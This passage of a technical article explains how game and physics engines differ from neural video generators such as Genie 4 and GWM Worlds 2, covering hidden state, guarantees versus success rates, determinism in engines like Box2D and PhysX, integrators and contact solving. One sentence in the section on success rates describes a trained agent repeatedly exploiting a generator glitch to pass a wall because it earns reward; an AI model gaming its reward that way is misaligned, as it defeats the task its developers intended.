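# Learned simulators and physics engines: what game engines guarantee that neural video generators do not

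## How a game engine and a video generator each produce the next frame

A game engine is software that takes a player's input, updates a stored game state according to written rules, and draws the result on a screen. Most engines for three-dimensional games include a physics engine, which updates the positions and velocities of simulated bodies by numerically solving written equations and constraints. Programmers have built games this way for decades, and robotics laboratories and makers of driverless cars use the same kind of software to test machines in simulation before using them in the real world.

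A video generator is a neural network that produces video frames from earlier frames, text or user actions. It learns how scenes usually continue by training on recorded video, rather than following rules its developers wrote. Older generators needed minutes to make a few seconds of video, but the fastest ones now respond to a keyboard while they run, so a person can walk through a generated place much as in a game. Developers have also begun to propose video generators for training artificial agents. Google DeepMind's product page *Genie 4* and the video company Runway's announcement *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) both list that use.

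Game engines and video generators compute different things, even when their output looks alike on screen. This affects what each can guarantee, such as that a wall will stay solid or that a room will look the same when the player comes back to it. The difference shows when a player stands in front of a locked chest without the key and presses the button to open it.

### The engine updates a state and then draws it

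Before the player presses the button, the engine already stores many values, including the player's position, the camera's direction and the contents of the player's bag (a torch and a rope). It also stores the chest's position in the room, the angle of its lid, its contents and a marker that it is "locked". These values are part of the state, the variables that, together with the next input, determine what the simulated world does next. If the game uses chance, the state also includes the current setting of its random-number generator.

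The engine runs a loop many times a second. It reads the keyboard and translates the button pressed into an action, "interact". It works out what the player is facing, often by extending an imaginary line forward from the camera until it hits something, and finds the chest within reach. Then it looks up two stored values, which record whether the chest is locked and whether the bag contains the brass key. The chest is locked and the key is missing, so the engine applies the rule a designer wrote for this case, playing a rattling sound and leaving the lid closed.

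After the rule has been applied, the physics engine moves every loose body forward by a fixed time step, commonly a sixtieth of a second, so that a hanging lamp swings a little and the player's feet stay on the floor. The step is fixed because its length affects the numerical answer, while the time it takes to draw a picture varies with the scene and the graphics card. The engine therefore tracks elapsed time and runs as many whole steps as fit into it, carrying any remainder over to the next round. If the last picture took a thirtieth of a second, for example, the engine runs two steps. It then draws the next frame.

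With s for the state, a for the player's action and o for the picture, or observation, the loop comes down to two lines:

s' = f(s, a)

o = g(s')

Here f covers both the rules and the physics, and g draws the frame. Drawing reads the state s but does not change it, so the chest would still be locked if the monitor were switched off. A saved game is little more than s written to disk.

The drawing function also discards much of the state. Suppose two saved games are identical except that the bag contains the key only in the second. The bag is closed, so g produces the same picture from both. When the player presses the button, f produces a rattle in the first game and an open chest in the second. The key in the bag is hidden state, the part of the state that a viewer cannot see in the current frame. So no function of the current picture and the button alone can give the right next frame in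 both games. The missing fact has to be stored somewhere, and an engine stores it in a named variable.

### The generator samples a likely frame

A video generator produces a new frame from past frames and a button press, without the explicit state and update rule that a game engine uses. A 720p frame (1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values each) contains about 2.8 million numbers, so a second of video at 24 frames per second contains more than 66 million. To reduce this, developers train an encoder network that compresses frames into a compact code and a decoder network that turns the code back into pixels. An encoder that replaced each block of eight by eight pixels with sixteen numbers would cut the frame to about 230,000 numbers, a twelfth of the original. Many encoders also compress across time, since neighbouring frames differ little. The generator works on these codes, and the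 decoder converts its output to pixels.

It produces a code by denoising. In one common recipe, the developers take the code z of a real frame during training and blend it with random noise ε:

z_τ = (1 − τ) z + τ ε

where τ runs from 0 (the clean code) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives the blend, the value of τ and whatever else it is to take into account, and learns to predict the direction ε − z that leads from the frame to the noise. To generate, the software starts from fresh noise at τ = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards in several steps until it reaches τ = 0, where it has a clean code for a frame that never existed.

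Denoising lets the network produce one definite outcome when several are possible. If the recordings contain chests that open and chests that stay shut, a network that had to output a single best guess, with a penalty for its squared error, would do best with the average of the two, an image with a half-transparent lid. Denoising instead draws one sample from a probability distribution. The outcome depends partly on the starting noise, so a second run with different noise may end differently.

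Many video generators denoise all the frames of a clip together, so each frame depends on later frames as well as earlier ones. This works for film but not for games, because the later frames would be generated before the player had pressed anything. Runway started with a model of this kind. Its engineers first trained the model on their own prompt format, but it was still too slow and still depended on later frames. They then trained it further into an autoregressive model, which generates each frame from earlier frames only. At 24 frames per second, such a model has about 42 milliseconds to complete all the denoising steps for each frame.

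A video generator receives the player's input as conditioning, which is information that steers its output. A developer who has recordings of play together with the buttons pressed can train a network to take the buttons directly. Runway's system takes text and camera movements, and the company's demonstration binds keys to prepared sentences. The W key might stand for "The character moves forward," and the left mouse button for "The character throws a ball." In a game engine, pressing a button requests an action, which the rules may block. Here the text describes the action as already happening, and nothing in the system that Runway describes first checks whether the character has a ball. If someone binds a button to "The character opens the chest," the conditioning steers the output towards an open chest whether or not the character has the key.

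The last ingredient is the context window, the span of earlier frames that a generator can still read when it produces the next one. In Runway's design the network reads the opening prompt and the first frame at every step, and after those only a sliding window of recent frames. As new frames come in, the software drops the oldest. The whole procedure then amounts to drawing a sample from

p(next frame | past frames, action)

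where "past frames" means those in the window, and the opening prompt stands silently alongside them.

When the player reaches the chest, the window contains some seconds of corridor and then the chest growing larger, and the conditioning contains the button press. The expression has no variable for the key. If the player picked up the key or walked past it long enough ago, the frames that showed it are no longer in the window. The model then generates the next frame based only on how recordings with similar frames and the same button press tend to continue. In much recorded play, chests open when people try them, so this one may open even if the player never picked up the key.

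Suppose that three in ten of the recorded players who reach such a chest have the key, and that nothing in the window shows whether a particular player has it. A generator that had learned the recordings perfectly would open the chest three times in ten, whether or not the player had the key. More training would not help, since 30 per cent is the correct probability given the window. The missing fact amounts to about 0.88 bits of information. This is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the true course of the game and the best prediction from the window at that moment, and a single stored variable recording whether the player has the key would reduce it to zero.

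*Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (2025) sets up a mathematical framework that covers most existing methods of frame-by-frame denoising. It measures how far generated videos diverge from true ones and finds two sources of divergence. One is this loss of the past, which the paper calls the memory bottleneck and proves to be unavoidable, although networks that explicitly use more past frames suffer less from it. The other is error accumulation. During play, a generator produces a rollout, a sequence in which each output is fed back in as input, so if a hinge is slightly misshapen in one frame, the next frame is based partly on that error.

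The frames in the window, the prompt and the network's cached intermediate results serve as a video generator's state. Together with the next input and a draw of noise, they determine what it generates next. The cache can also hold information from frames that have left the window, because the network computed the entries for recent frames while it still had access to older ones. Training could therefore lead a network to encode "has the key" in the cached values. But the design doesn't require this, and it gives developers no labelled place to read or correct the value. Some researchers are trying to add one. *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers*, for example, uses trainable "registers" for each player's status.

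### Networks that keep an explicit state

A learned simulator is any trained network used to predict what happens next, whether it predicts pixels or state variables. Video generators are one family of learned simulators. Another family uses no pixels and instead takes in the positions and recent velocities of a set of points. These points may be particles that represent water or sand, or the corners of a mesh, the net of small triangles or other cells that describes a cloth or a metal plate. A typical network of this sort links each point to its near neighbours and passes numbers along the links for several rounds, so that its result for each point depends on the surroundings. It then outputs an acceleration for every point. Ordinary arithmetic turns the accelerations into new velocities and positions, which become the next input.

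In the notation of the engine loop, the network replaces f, or the physical part of it, and leaves s and g unchanged. If the key is a clump of particles inside a bag, it has coordinates whether or not a camera points at it, and a program can look them up an hour later. The weakness is that engineers fit f to examples, so unless they add a separate constraint, only training keeps the lid from sinking through the side of the chest. The state includes "locked" only if someone adds it as a variable.

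A particle network also needs training data in which the position of every point is known, and these data usually come from a conventional physics engine. A video generator can learn from ordinary footage, which is far more plentiful. This partly explains why publicly available systems work in pixels. It also means that evidence about one kind of system does not carry over to the other. For example, if a particle network tracks a splash accurately for a thousand steps, we can infer very little from that about a generated video of a splash.

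### The systems of late 2026

Playable video generators are recent. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the development of Google's Genie systems with Shlomi Fruchter, says a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber was one of those that popularised the term "world model", the industry's usual name for such networks. GameNGen, which generated the shooting game *Doom*, and Oasis, a clone of the building game *Minecraft* from Decart and Etched, both appeared in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that Oasis players who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground got a brand new world, as one would expect once the window holds little of the old scene. In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2, which turned a single image into a three-dimensional place that a person or an agent could explore with keyboard and mouse. Willison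 judged that it at least partly dealt with the forgetting. Its successor, Genie 3, reached the public in January 2026. In *Project Genie*, Google set a limit of 60 seconds and warned that worlds might not always follow real-world physics and that characters could be slow to respond. Fruchter described that version of the service to Google as a simulation "with no game engine running in the background".

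Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the current version of Genie in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan got access on 18 November, according to Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026), and outside software developers got access a day later. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) gives the resolution as 720p. The player steers with a keyboard and mouse and can type prompts to change the scene as it runs, such as by changing the weather, adding a character or switching the camera angle. The model also generates sound, and one of Google's Gemini models interprets the prompts and plans events.

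Genie 4 sessions are short, with "around a minute of continuous interaction" according to Google DeepMind, about the same as Genie 3 in January. The company also states that visual details and object permanence (whether a thing continues to exist and stays the same thing) can drift, especially as a session goes on, after several complicated prompts, or when the player moves around the scene. Interactions among several independent agents remain a research problem, and the model does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. Legible writing often appears only if the opening description contained the words. For the chest, object permanence matters most, because it concerns things that the player can see or could see a moment ago. A key in a closed bag is a harder case, and Google DeepMind describes no stored record of what a character carries.

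Runway released GWM Worlds 2 as a research preview on 3 September 2026. It generates 720p video at 24 frames a second, with sound, and sessions have no preset length. Comparing this with Genie 4's minute can mislead, because a sliding window lets the video run indefinitely while the network reads only the latest stretch of it. Runway doesn't say how long that stretch is, but it says that long-term memory is imperfect and that very quick camera turns can degrade textures and shapes. It also reports better quality when a user writes out all the actions in advance, since the text can then describe what comes into view as the camera turns. In live play, the model has to generate the far side of a room from only the opening prompt, the first frame and the recent frames, whereas a game engine has the far wall in its state from the start.

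Runway's prompt format comes closer to written rules than anything on Google's page. The opening prompt can describe the scene, its characters, and "laws", which cover anything from gravity and collisions to what a character can do. A user could write that the chest opens only for someone who holds the brass key, and the generator would have that sentence available at every frame. But applying the rule also requires a record of whether the player has the key. The network computes its internal version of the opening prompt and first frame from those two alone, so nothing that happens during play can update it. The moment when the player picked up the key stays in the sliding window only until the software drops it. Runway concedes that making full use of text control can require an external program that tracks the state of the world and writes the actions during play. For the chest, that program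 would store whether the player has the key, check this when the player pressed the button, and, if the key was missing, send the generator a sentence saying that the lid rattles and stays shut.

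## What counts as a guarantee, and why repeatability is not enough

An external program of the kind Runway describes can determine whether the player has the key, but the generator still has to draw a closed lid when it receives the sentence about the rattle. If it did so 999 times in 1,000, most players would never see it fail. But a high success rate is not a guarantee, so a designer who has hidden the end of the story in that chest can't rely on it staying shut.

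A guarantee is a property that holds for every state and every input within stated assumptions. In the notation of the engine loop, the guarantee for the chest is:

for every state s and action a, if the chest is locked in s and open in f(s, a), then the bag contains the key in s

The word "every" covers situations that no tester has tried, such as a player who presses the button while falling past the chest. The guarantee depends just as much on its assumptions, which are that nobody edits the saved game, no other part of the program can open the lid, and the computer's memory works. If a designer later adds a spell that opens locks, the guarantee fails even though the code for the key hasn't changed.

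Accuracy, meaning how well a simulation matches the real world, is a separate matter. A game in which gravity points upwards is inaccurate, but its developers can still guarantee that every dropped cup accelerates towards the ceiling at 9.8 metres per second squared. Such a game is rule-consistent, meaning that it applies the same rule wherever the rule's conditions hold, whether or not the rule is true of the real world. A network trained on real footage could generate cups that fall convincingly in nearly every clip, without any guarantee that the cup in the next clip will do the same.

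### Construction, proof and testing

The simplest way to guarantee a rule is to write the program so that it cannot break it. If only one function in the game can open the chest's lid, and that function first checks for the key, the chest cannot be opened without the key. Neural networks can have such guarantees too, though usually modest ones. If a network's last operation squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, every colour value will lie in that range, whatever the training videos contained. The chest rule is harder to guarantee because no single number in the generator's output represents whether the lid is open, so a final operation has no single value to constrain.

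Some properties don't come from any single line of code, so developers need to prove them. For example, when two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ collide, the engine gives one a push J and the other the opposite push, −J, so their velocities change by J/m₁ and −J/m₂. The total momentum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, changes by J − J, which is zero. This is true for any J, so the engine conserves momentum in the collision even if it badly misjudges the force. Total momentum is an invariant here, a relation that must hold at every step. If an invariant holds at the start and each step preserves it, it holds however long the game runs. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

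Testing can amount to a proof when there are few enough cases to test them all. If the rule for opening a chest depends only on whether the chest is locked and whether the player has the key, four tests cover every case. A video generator's input includes a window of frames, and the number of possible 720p frames, with 256 levels for each colour value, has more than six million digits. Testers can only try a sample of these inputs, which can support a claim about how often the generator follows a rule but can't guarantee that it always will.

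### What a success rate is worth

Suppose that a generator gets each frame right with probability 0.999, where "right" means that nothing in the frame breaks a rule of the game, and that errors in different frames are independent. A minute of video at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. The probability that all of them are right is

0.999^1440 ≈ 0.24

so about three sessions in four contain at least one error. For 99 per cent of sessions to be free of errors, the failure rate q has to satisfy (1 − q)^1440 = 0.99, which gives about 7 failures per million frames. That is more than 140 times better than one in a thousand, and at the same rate only 55 per cent of hour-long sessions would be free of errors.

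Showing that a generator is this reliable takes a lot of testing. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This bound, known as the rule of three, shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Showing that the rate is below 7 per million takes roughly 430,000 frames without an error, or five hours of video. The same five hours, run as 300 one-minute sessions without a failure, would show that the session failure rate is below 1 per cent. If one session failed, the tester would need about 475 sessions to show the same.

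These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A generator builds each frame on earlier ones, so a wall that vanishes may well stay missing for a while. Suppose one frame in a thousand is still wrong on average, but the wrong frames come in runs of 144, or six seconds. A session then contains 1.44 wrong frames on average, which is one run per hundred sessions, and about 99 per cent of sessions are clean. Because the same score per frame is compatible with either 24 or 99 per cent clean sessions, the share of clean sessions has to be measured directly.

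The target of 7 per million still holds if errors are not independent. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances for each frame, so a rate of 7 per million keeps it to about 1 per cent however the errors cluster. But the test becomes weaker, because five hours of frames from one continuous run provide much less evidence than 430,000 independent trials. If the failure rate rises as a session goes on, testing short clips will also miss the increase.

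An average error rate can also hide situations in which the generator often fails. If errors occur only when the player turns right round, and then half the time, testers who turn round once every 500 frames will measure one error per thousand frames. A player who has noticed the fault and keeps turning round will see an error on about half of those turns. An artificial agent rewarded for getting past a wall will also keep turning round if that works, because its training reinforces whatever earns the reward. A success rate holds only for players who behave much as the testers did, whereas a guarantee covers every input, including those from people trying to break the game.

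### Why the same program can give different answers

Determinism is the guarantee that the same starting state and inputs always give the same result. Engine developers usually take "the same" to mean identical down to the last bit. Many physics engines lack this property even when they use no random numbers, mainly because of the way computers round numbers.

Engines store positions and velocities as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit format) and round off the rest. As a result, the order of a calculation can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In a game, the discrepancy usually affects only the last digit of some velocity. But each step starts from the result of the one before, so the discrepancy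 can grow. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, part of the manual for a physics engine that robotics researchers use, warns that small differences grow exponentially in many physical systems.

Box2D (2024), an open-source physics engine for two-dimensional games, explains how the order comes to vary. Its version 3 splits the work among threads, streams of instructions that run in parallel on different processor cores. Several threads look for bodies that have come into contact and add them to a shared list. Because the cores' speeds vary, the order of the list changes from run to run, and the solver, which calculates the forces between touching bodies, gives different results for different orders. The usual safeguard, an atomic operation, stops two threads from writing to the same slot but doesn't control which writes first. Box2D instead has each thread mark its findings in a private array of bits. The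 main thread then merges these arrays into one whose order doesn't depend on the cores' speeds.

Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, can also change results. Many have a "fast-math" setting that rearranges arithmetic for speed. They may also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. Some processors lack that instruction, and compilers differ in when they use it. Standard mathematical functions can also vary between platforms, as a common function for computing angles did in Box2D's tests.

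Box2D gives identical results on different kinds of machine using ordinary floating-point numbers. It does this by avoiding fast-math, turning off fused multiply-add and using its own versions of the angle functions, with no noticeable loss of speed. Developers had long believed that identical results required fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every quantity as a whole number of tiny units.

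### What engine developers promise

The Box2D project now promises the same result from run to run, with any number of threads, and across the processors and compilers it supports. This determinism comes partly from how the engine is built, but the project calls it "a brittle feature" and tests it on every proposed change to the code. The test drops a set of hinged bodies and waits until they come to rest. It then checks how many time steps that took (310 when the project described the test) and a hash of the final positions and rotations. A hash is a short code computed from a larger set of data, and almost any change in the data changes it. The test covers only one scenario, chosen to exercise the features most likely to cause trouble, so a pass is good evidence, but not proof, that a change has broken nothing.

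Rapier's *Determinism*, from the documentation for an engine written in Rust, is unusually explicit about assumptions. By default, two runs match if they use the same machine, Rapier version and compiler version, and add and remove every body in the same order. Results may differ completely between two computers unless the developer chooses a cross-platform option. Rapier's JavaScript version guarantees matching hashes across browsers, operating systems and processors.

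Jolt Physics, another open-source engine, offers a more cautious promise. It has a build option to "attempt cross platform determinism", which also overrides the setting for fused multiply-add. Jolt Physics' *Release Notes* describe two bugs that show why the caution is sensible. With the option on, some simulations still differed between macOS and other systems because a standard sorting routine treated equal items differently there. The other bug came from negating a vector of zeros, which produced different bits on ARM and x86 processors. Floating-point numbers have both a positive and a negative zero, which count as equal but produce different hashes. Jolt's developers have fixed both bugs, but until then the promise was false in cases that their earlier tests had evidently missed.

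PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, has "limited determinism", according to NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide*. Results can differ between platforms, between compilers, and between optimised and unoptimised builds from the same compiler. On one platform, NVIDIA expects identical results if the program recreates the scene in the same order, makes the same calls on the same frames and keeps its time steps consistent. Even then, adding one body that never touches anything can change how all the others move. An optional setting for "enhanced determinism" removes this effect but reduces performance. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Sims are no longer deterministic when multi-threading is enabled and rigidbodies overlap*, the setting turns off some optimisations that group constraints into batches. An extra body can change the grouping, which changes the order of the arithmetic.

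The guarantee also depends on what the engine simulates. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a page in the documentation for the robot-training simulator Isaac Lab, says that PhysX gives identical results for rigid bodies and jointed mechanisms on the same hardware and software version. PhysX does not guarantee this for cloth and soft bodies.

The MuJoCo manual states that "MuJoCo simulations are deterministic" and specifies what a user must save to continue a run exactly. Besides positions and velocities, the user must save the previous step's accelerations, because the solver starts each step from them to save time (a "warm start"). Without them, a restored run will produce very slightly different numbers, which can soon lead to visibly different motion. The complete set, which MuJoCo calls the integration state, contains every input to the calculation, so two copies with the same integration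 state give identical results.

MuJoCo also has a version for graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of small cores and can run many simulated worlds at once. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this version is not deterministic because of atomic operations. The same code is deterministic on an ordinary processor. The equations of motion are the same in both cases, so determinism depends on the combination of code, compiler and hardware.

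### Replays and multiplayer games

Some games work only if their simulation is deterministic. In lockstep multiplayer, each player's computer runs the entire simulation and sends the others only its own player's commands. In a strategy game with 1,000 tanks, each described by a dozen 32-bit numbers, sending every tank's state 60 times a second would take almost 3 megabytes per second, while a few mouse clicks take a handful of bytes. But if one machine rounds a single number differently, a tank may survive a shot on that machine that destroys it on all the others, and the players' simulations no longer match from then on.

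Gaffer On Games' *Floating Point Determinism* quotes a developer at Gas Powered Games, which made the strategy game *Supreme Commander*. The developer reports no trouble with differing results among more than a million customers with AMD and Intel processors, and says such differences would have broken replays and multiplayer. The studio used a fast floating-point setting that Box2D's guidance is never to use. The two accounts are compatible if every player runs the same compiled program, because the compiler then rearranges the arithmetic once, in the same way for everyone. Another developer quoted there says floating-point arithmetic can be fully deterministic with a single compiler and a single processor instruction set. Gas Powered Games did have problems with some outside physics software, whose solvers could run fewer rounds of calculation on faster processors.

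Replays also depend on determinism. Box2D (2026) introduced a recording system so that users could report bugs from games whose code isn't available to the project. A recording holds one complete snapshot of the simulated world, followed by every later call to the engine, such as "push this body" or "advance one step". The viewer restores the snapshot and runs the simulation again, checking a hash of positions and velocities at each step. Without determinism, the recording would need a snapshot for every step, and it might still fail to reproduce the bug.

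Online action games often also need to rewind. To hide network delay, a player's computer predicts what will happen. If the prediction differs from the server's result, the computer rolls back to the server's version and simulates forward again. This requires the engine to restore everything that affects the next step, including data that never appear on the screen. Box2D could not do this in 2024, but its snapshots now make it possible, provided that the game's own code is also deterministic. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* warns that PhysX may produce a different result when replaying from a state saved while bodies were touching, because the saved file can't hold the engine's internal contact data. It suggests starting again from the beginning instead.

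### Seeds and batches in neural networks

A video generator starts each frame from random noise, but the noise is the easiest part to reproduce. Software normally produces "random" numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. With the noise fixed, denoising is ordinary arithmetic. To repeat a session, a developer would need the seed, the network's weights, the opening prompt and image, and every key press together with the frame at which it arrived.

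The arithmetic is harder to repeat exactly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discusses this problem in language models, whose output can vary between runs even on a user's own hardware. It cites a common hypothesis that combines the same two causes as in physics engines, rounding and cores that finish in an unpredictable order. Video generators run similar calculations on the same kind of chip, so they face the same risk.

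Results can change even when they don't depend on which GPU core finishes first. A company that serves many users saves money by batching requests, so that the GPU processes several at once. Inside the network, each output number is a sum of thousands of products, and the software splits this sum into parts that the cores add up separately. The split can depend on the batch size. For example, the products may be added in four groups when a request runs alone, but in two when it runs alongside seven others. The rounding then differs in the last digits, even with the same seed, prompt and key presses. A user's video can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, much as a PhysX simulation can depend on a body that touches nothing.

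Developers can prevent this by fixing the batch size, or by using routines that always add in the same order, usually with some loss of speed. They also have to keep the hardware and software versions constant, as with PhysX. A repeatable video generator is therefore a realistic goal on a single machine that one developer controls.

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 works on world models and concluded that such models fall short of traditional simulators in areas including the reproducibility of long runs and formal guarantees of physical law. Fixed seeds and a fixed order of floating-point addition would largely provide reproducibility in the sense of getting the same session twice, but they would not help guarantee physical law. Wang and colleagues describe current world models as sampling from a learned distribution rather than solving physical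 equations, and fixing the seed does not change that distribution.

### A repeatable miracle and a fair die

Imagine a video generator whose developers have done all this work, so it is perfectly deterministic. A player without the key presses the button, and the chest opens and floats up through the ceiling. The player restarts a thousand times with the same seed and the same inputs at the same frames. Each run matches the first in every pixel and breaks the same two rules.

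Determinism requires only that the same state and input always produce the same result, whatever that result is. If the player presses the button one frame later, the chest may stay shut, and that result will be just as repeatable. A rule has to hold across different situations, so that no player without the key can open the chest, whatever direction they approach from. A thousand identical replays therefore count as a single trial for the rule of three, and a tester has to change the inputs to learn whether the key is always required.

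Physics engines show the same gap in a milder form. A user of the Havok engine built two similar piles of bodies in one scene and found that they always collapsed differently. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is it possible for Havok to be deterministic in this scenario?*, two simulations with the same inputs will match, but Havok can't guarantee that similar piles in different parts of one world will behave the same way. The user confirmed that each launch gave the same result. The engine applies the same contact rules to both piles, so the difference probably comes from rounding and processing order. Wang and colleagues report a more serious problem in world models, where identical actions can have inconsistent visual consequences at different times.

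Suppose an engine lets the player pick the lock. It rolls a die, using electrical noise in the hardware for randomness, and opens the chest on a five or a six. Two runs with the same button presses can end differently, so the engine isn't repeatable. It is still rule-consistent, because the chest never opens on a four or for someone who hasn't tried the lock. If r is the roll, the engine computes s' = f(s, a, r), and its developers can guarantee both facts for every state, action and roll. If they also want exact replays, they can save the rolls along with the button presses.

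This engine's die opens the chest one time in three, about as often as the generator, which opened it three times in ten. The die roll is part of the engine's rules, and everyone who tries the lock faces the same odds. The generator, however, is guessing whether the player has the key, because that fact has dropped out of its window. Fixing the seed would only make the guess permanent, so a player who has the key could find the chest shut on every replay.

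## What a physics engine enforces and where it breaks

The check for the key and the roll of the die are discrete rules, which work on whole numbers and yes-or-no values. Computers can do this arithmetic without rounding. If a player with 30 coins buys a torch for 12, the purse holds exactly 18, and it will still hold 18 a million frames later if nothing changes it. A developer can lose this exactness by choosing the wrong number format. A score stored in 32-bit floating point stops rising at 16,777,216 when points are added one at a time, because each new total rounds back to that number. An ordinary 32-bit integer would keep the score exact up to about 2.1 billion.

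When a player with the key opens the chest, the physics engine, rather than the game's rules, has to make the lid swing on its hinge, hit the wall behind it and come to rest. Position, velocity and force vary continuously, but the engine computes them only at discrete time steps and with limited precision. Its developers can therefore guarantee less about how the lid moves than about whether the lock opens.

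### One step of physics

The engine starts each step with the forces that don't come from contact, such as gravity, motors and the player's push. It uses them to compute each body's free velocity, the velocity the body would have at the end of the step if it touched nothing. Collision detection then looks for shapes that overlap or nearly overlap. For each pair it returns the gap between the surfaces (negative if they overlap), the nearest points and the direction a contact force would push. Next, a solver computes the forces that keep bodies from passing through each other and joints from coming apart. Finally, the engine adds the effect of those forces to the velocities and uses the new velocities to move the bodies. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) sets out this sequence and the mathematics behind it.

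Errors can enter before the solver starts. To save time, engines usually test simplified shapes for collisions. An engine may treat a vase with looped handles as a plain cylinder, so a stick that should pass through a handle bounces off. Even with the right shapes, finding the contact points is hard. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison by Erleben in which none of eight methods gave correct contact information in every test.

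Engines handle joints such as the lid's hinge in two ways. Game engines typically store the lid as a free body, with six coordinates for its position and orientation, and rely on the solver to hold it to the chest. If the solver's forces are slightly wrong, the lid drifts off its hinge. Many robotics simulators instead store only the lid's angle and calculate its position from that. Errors in the forces can't pull the hinge apart, because no value of the angle describes a detached lid. In the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, the developers advise against holding joints together with solver forces, because it is slower and less accurate. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022) criticises one version of the open-source engine Bullet for the same weakness.

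### Two ways to step a spring forward

An integrator handles the last part of the step, updating velocities and positions. A body on a spring shows how much the choice of integrator matters. Let x be the body's displacement from its rest position and v its velocity, in units where its acceleration is −x. Its energy is then (x² + v²)/2, which should stay constant without friction.

The most obvious integrator, explicit Euler, computes both new values from the old ones:

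x₁ = x₀ + h v₀

v₁ = v₀ − h x₀

where h is the time step. If we square both lines and add them, the terms in x₀v₀ cancel:

x₁² + v₁² = (1 + h²)(x₀² + v₀²)

With h = 0.1, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. After 1,000 steps, or about 16 swings, it is about 21,000 times too large, and the body swings about 145 times as far as it should. A smaller step slows the growth without stopping it. With h = 0.01, the energy still grows by a factor of 2.7 over the same 16 swings.

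Semi-implicit Euler differs in one place. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

v₁ = v₀ − h x₀

x₁ = x₀ + h v₁

This method exactly preserves the quantity Q = x² + v² − hxv. To check this, we can write Q after the step and substitute the second line twice:

Q₁ = x₁(x₁ − h v₁) + v₁² = x₁x₀ + v₁² = x₀² + h x₀v₁ + v₁²

For Q before the step, we use the first line twice:

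Q₀ = x₀² + v₀(v₀ − h x₀) = x₀² + v₀v₁ = x₀² + h x₀v₁ + v₁²

The two are equal, so Q stays constant, apart from rounding. The energy still varies, but within limits. The magnitude of xv is at most half of x² + v², so Q stays within 5 per cent of x² + v² when h = 0.1. A body released at x = 1 therefore keeps x² + v² between 0.952 and 1.053, however long the simulation runs.

The energy stays bounded only if h is less than 2 in these units. In a game that runs 60 steps a second, this means a spring must oscillate fewer than about 19 times a second. A stiffer spring's oscillations will grow without limit. The simulated spring also runs about 0.04 per cent fast, so it slowly gets ahead of a real one even though its energy stays bounded.

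Most simulation software uses semi-implicit Euler, according to Beker and colleagues, and MuJoCo doesn't offer explicit Euler. But the proof above covers one simple spring, and simulations of more complicated mechanisms can still diverge or lose energy. One of MuJoCo's examples is an elaborate pendulum that quickly diverges under two of the engine's four integrators, including the one its developers recommend for most models, and loses energy under a third. It conserves energy well only under a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step. The developers found this method better for energy-conserving systems even when they gave the faster integrators a step a quarter as long, so that both required the same amount of computation.

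### Contact and friction as conditions

A floor pushes on a box only while the two touch, and it never pulls. To express this, let d be the gap between two surfaces at the start of the step, v the speed at which they separate at the end of it (negative if they are closing) and N the force that pushes them apart. The gap after the step will be about d + hv. The solver has to find a force for which

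d + hv ≥ 0, N ≥ 0 and N × (d + hv) = 0

A complementarity condition requires the new gap and the contact force N to be non-negative, and at least one of them to be zero. Suppose a one-kilogram box rests on the floor and the game runs 60 steps a second. Without a contact force, gravity would give the box a downward speed of 0.16 metres per second and push it 2.7 millimetres into the floor by the end of the step. The solver therefore sets N to 9.8 newtons, which brings v to zero. If the player pulls the box upwards with 15 newtons, the gap opens, so N must be zero.

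Coulomb's law of friction adds a sideways force T of at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction for the two surfaces. While the surfaces stick, T takes whatever value prevents sliding. Once they slide, T equals μN and points against the motion. With μ = 0.4, our box resists a push of up to 3.9 newtons. A push of 5 newtons makes it slide, and friction cancels 3.9 of the 5.

These conditions don't always determine a single answer. If the box rests on four corners, the four upward forces must add up to its weight and balance front to back and side to side. That makes three conditions for four forces, so many ways of sharing the load produce the same motion. Beker and colleagues explain that with friction, even the motion can have several solutions, and that a body wedged between opposing surfaces may have none. When there are several solutions, the result can depend on the solver's starting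 guess and the order in which it processes the contacts, which is partly why determinism takes so much care.

### Why engines accept approximate forces

With a single contact, the engine can check in turn whether the surfaces separate, stick or slide. With several, each contact affects the others, so they can't be solved separately. A stack of five boxes, each resting on four corners, has 20 contacts and about 3.5 billion combinations of the three outcomes. No known algorithm solves the exact problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the number of contacts.

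Game engines mostly compute contact forces with an iterative method called projected Gauss–Seidel. It visits the contacts one at a time, correcting the force at each while holding the others fixed. One pass through all the contacts is called a sweep. To keep up with the display, the engine stops after a fixed number of sweeps, whether or not the forces are right.

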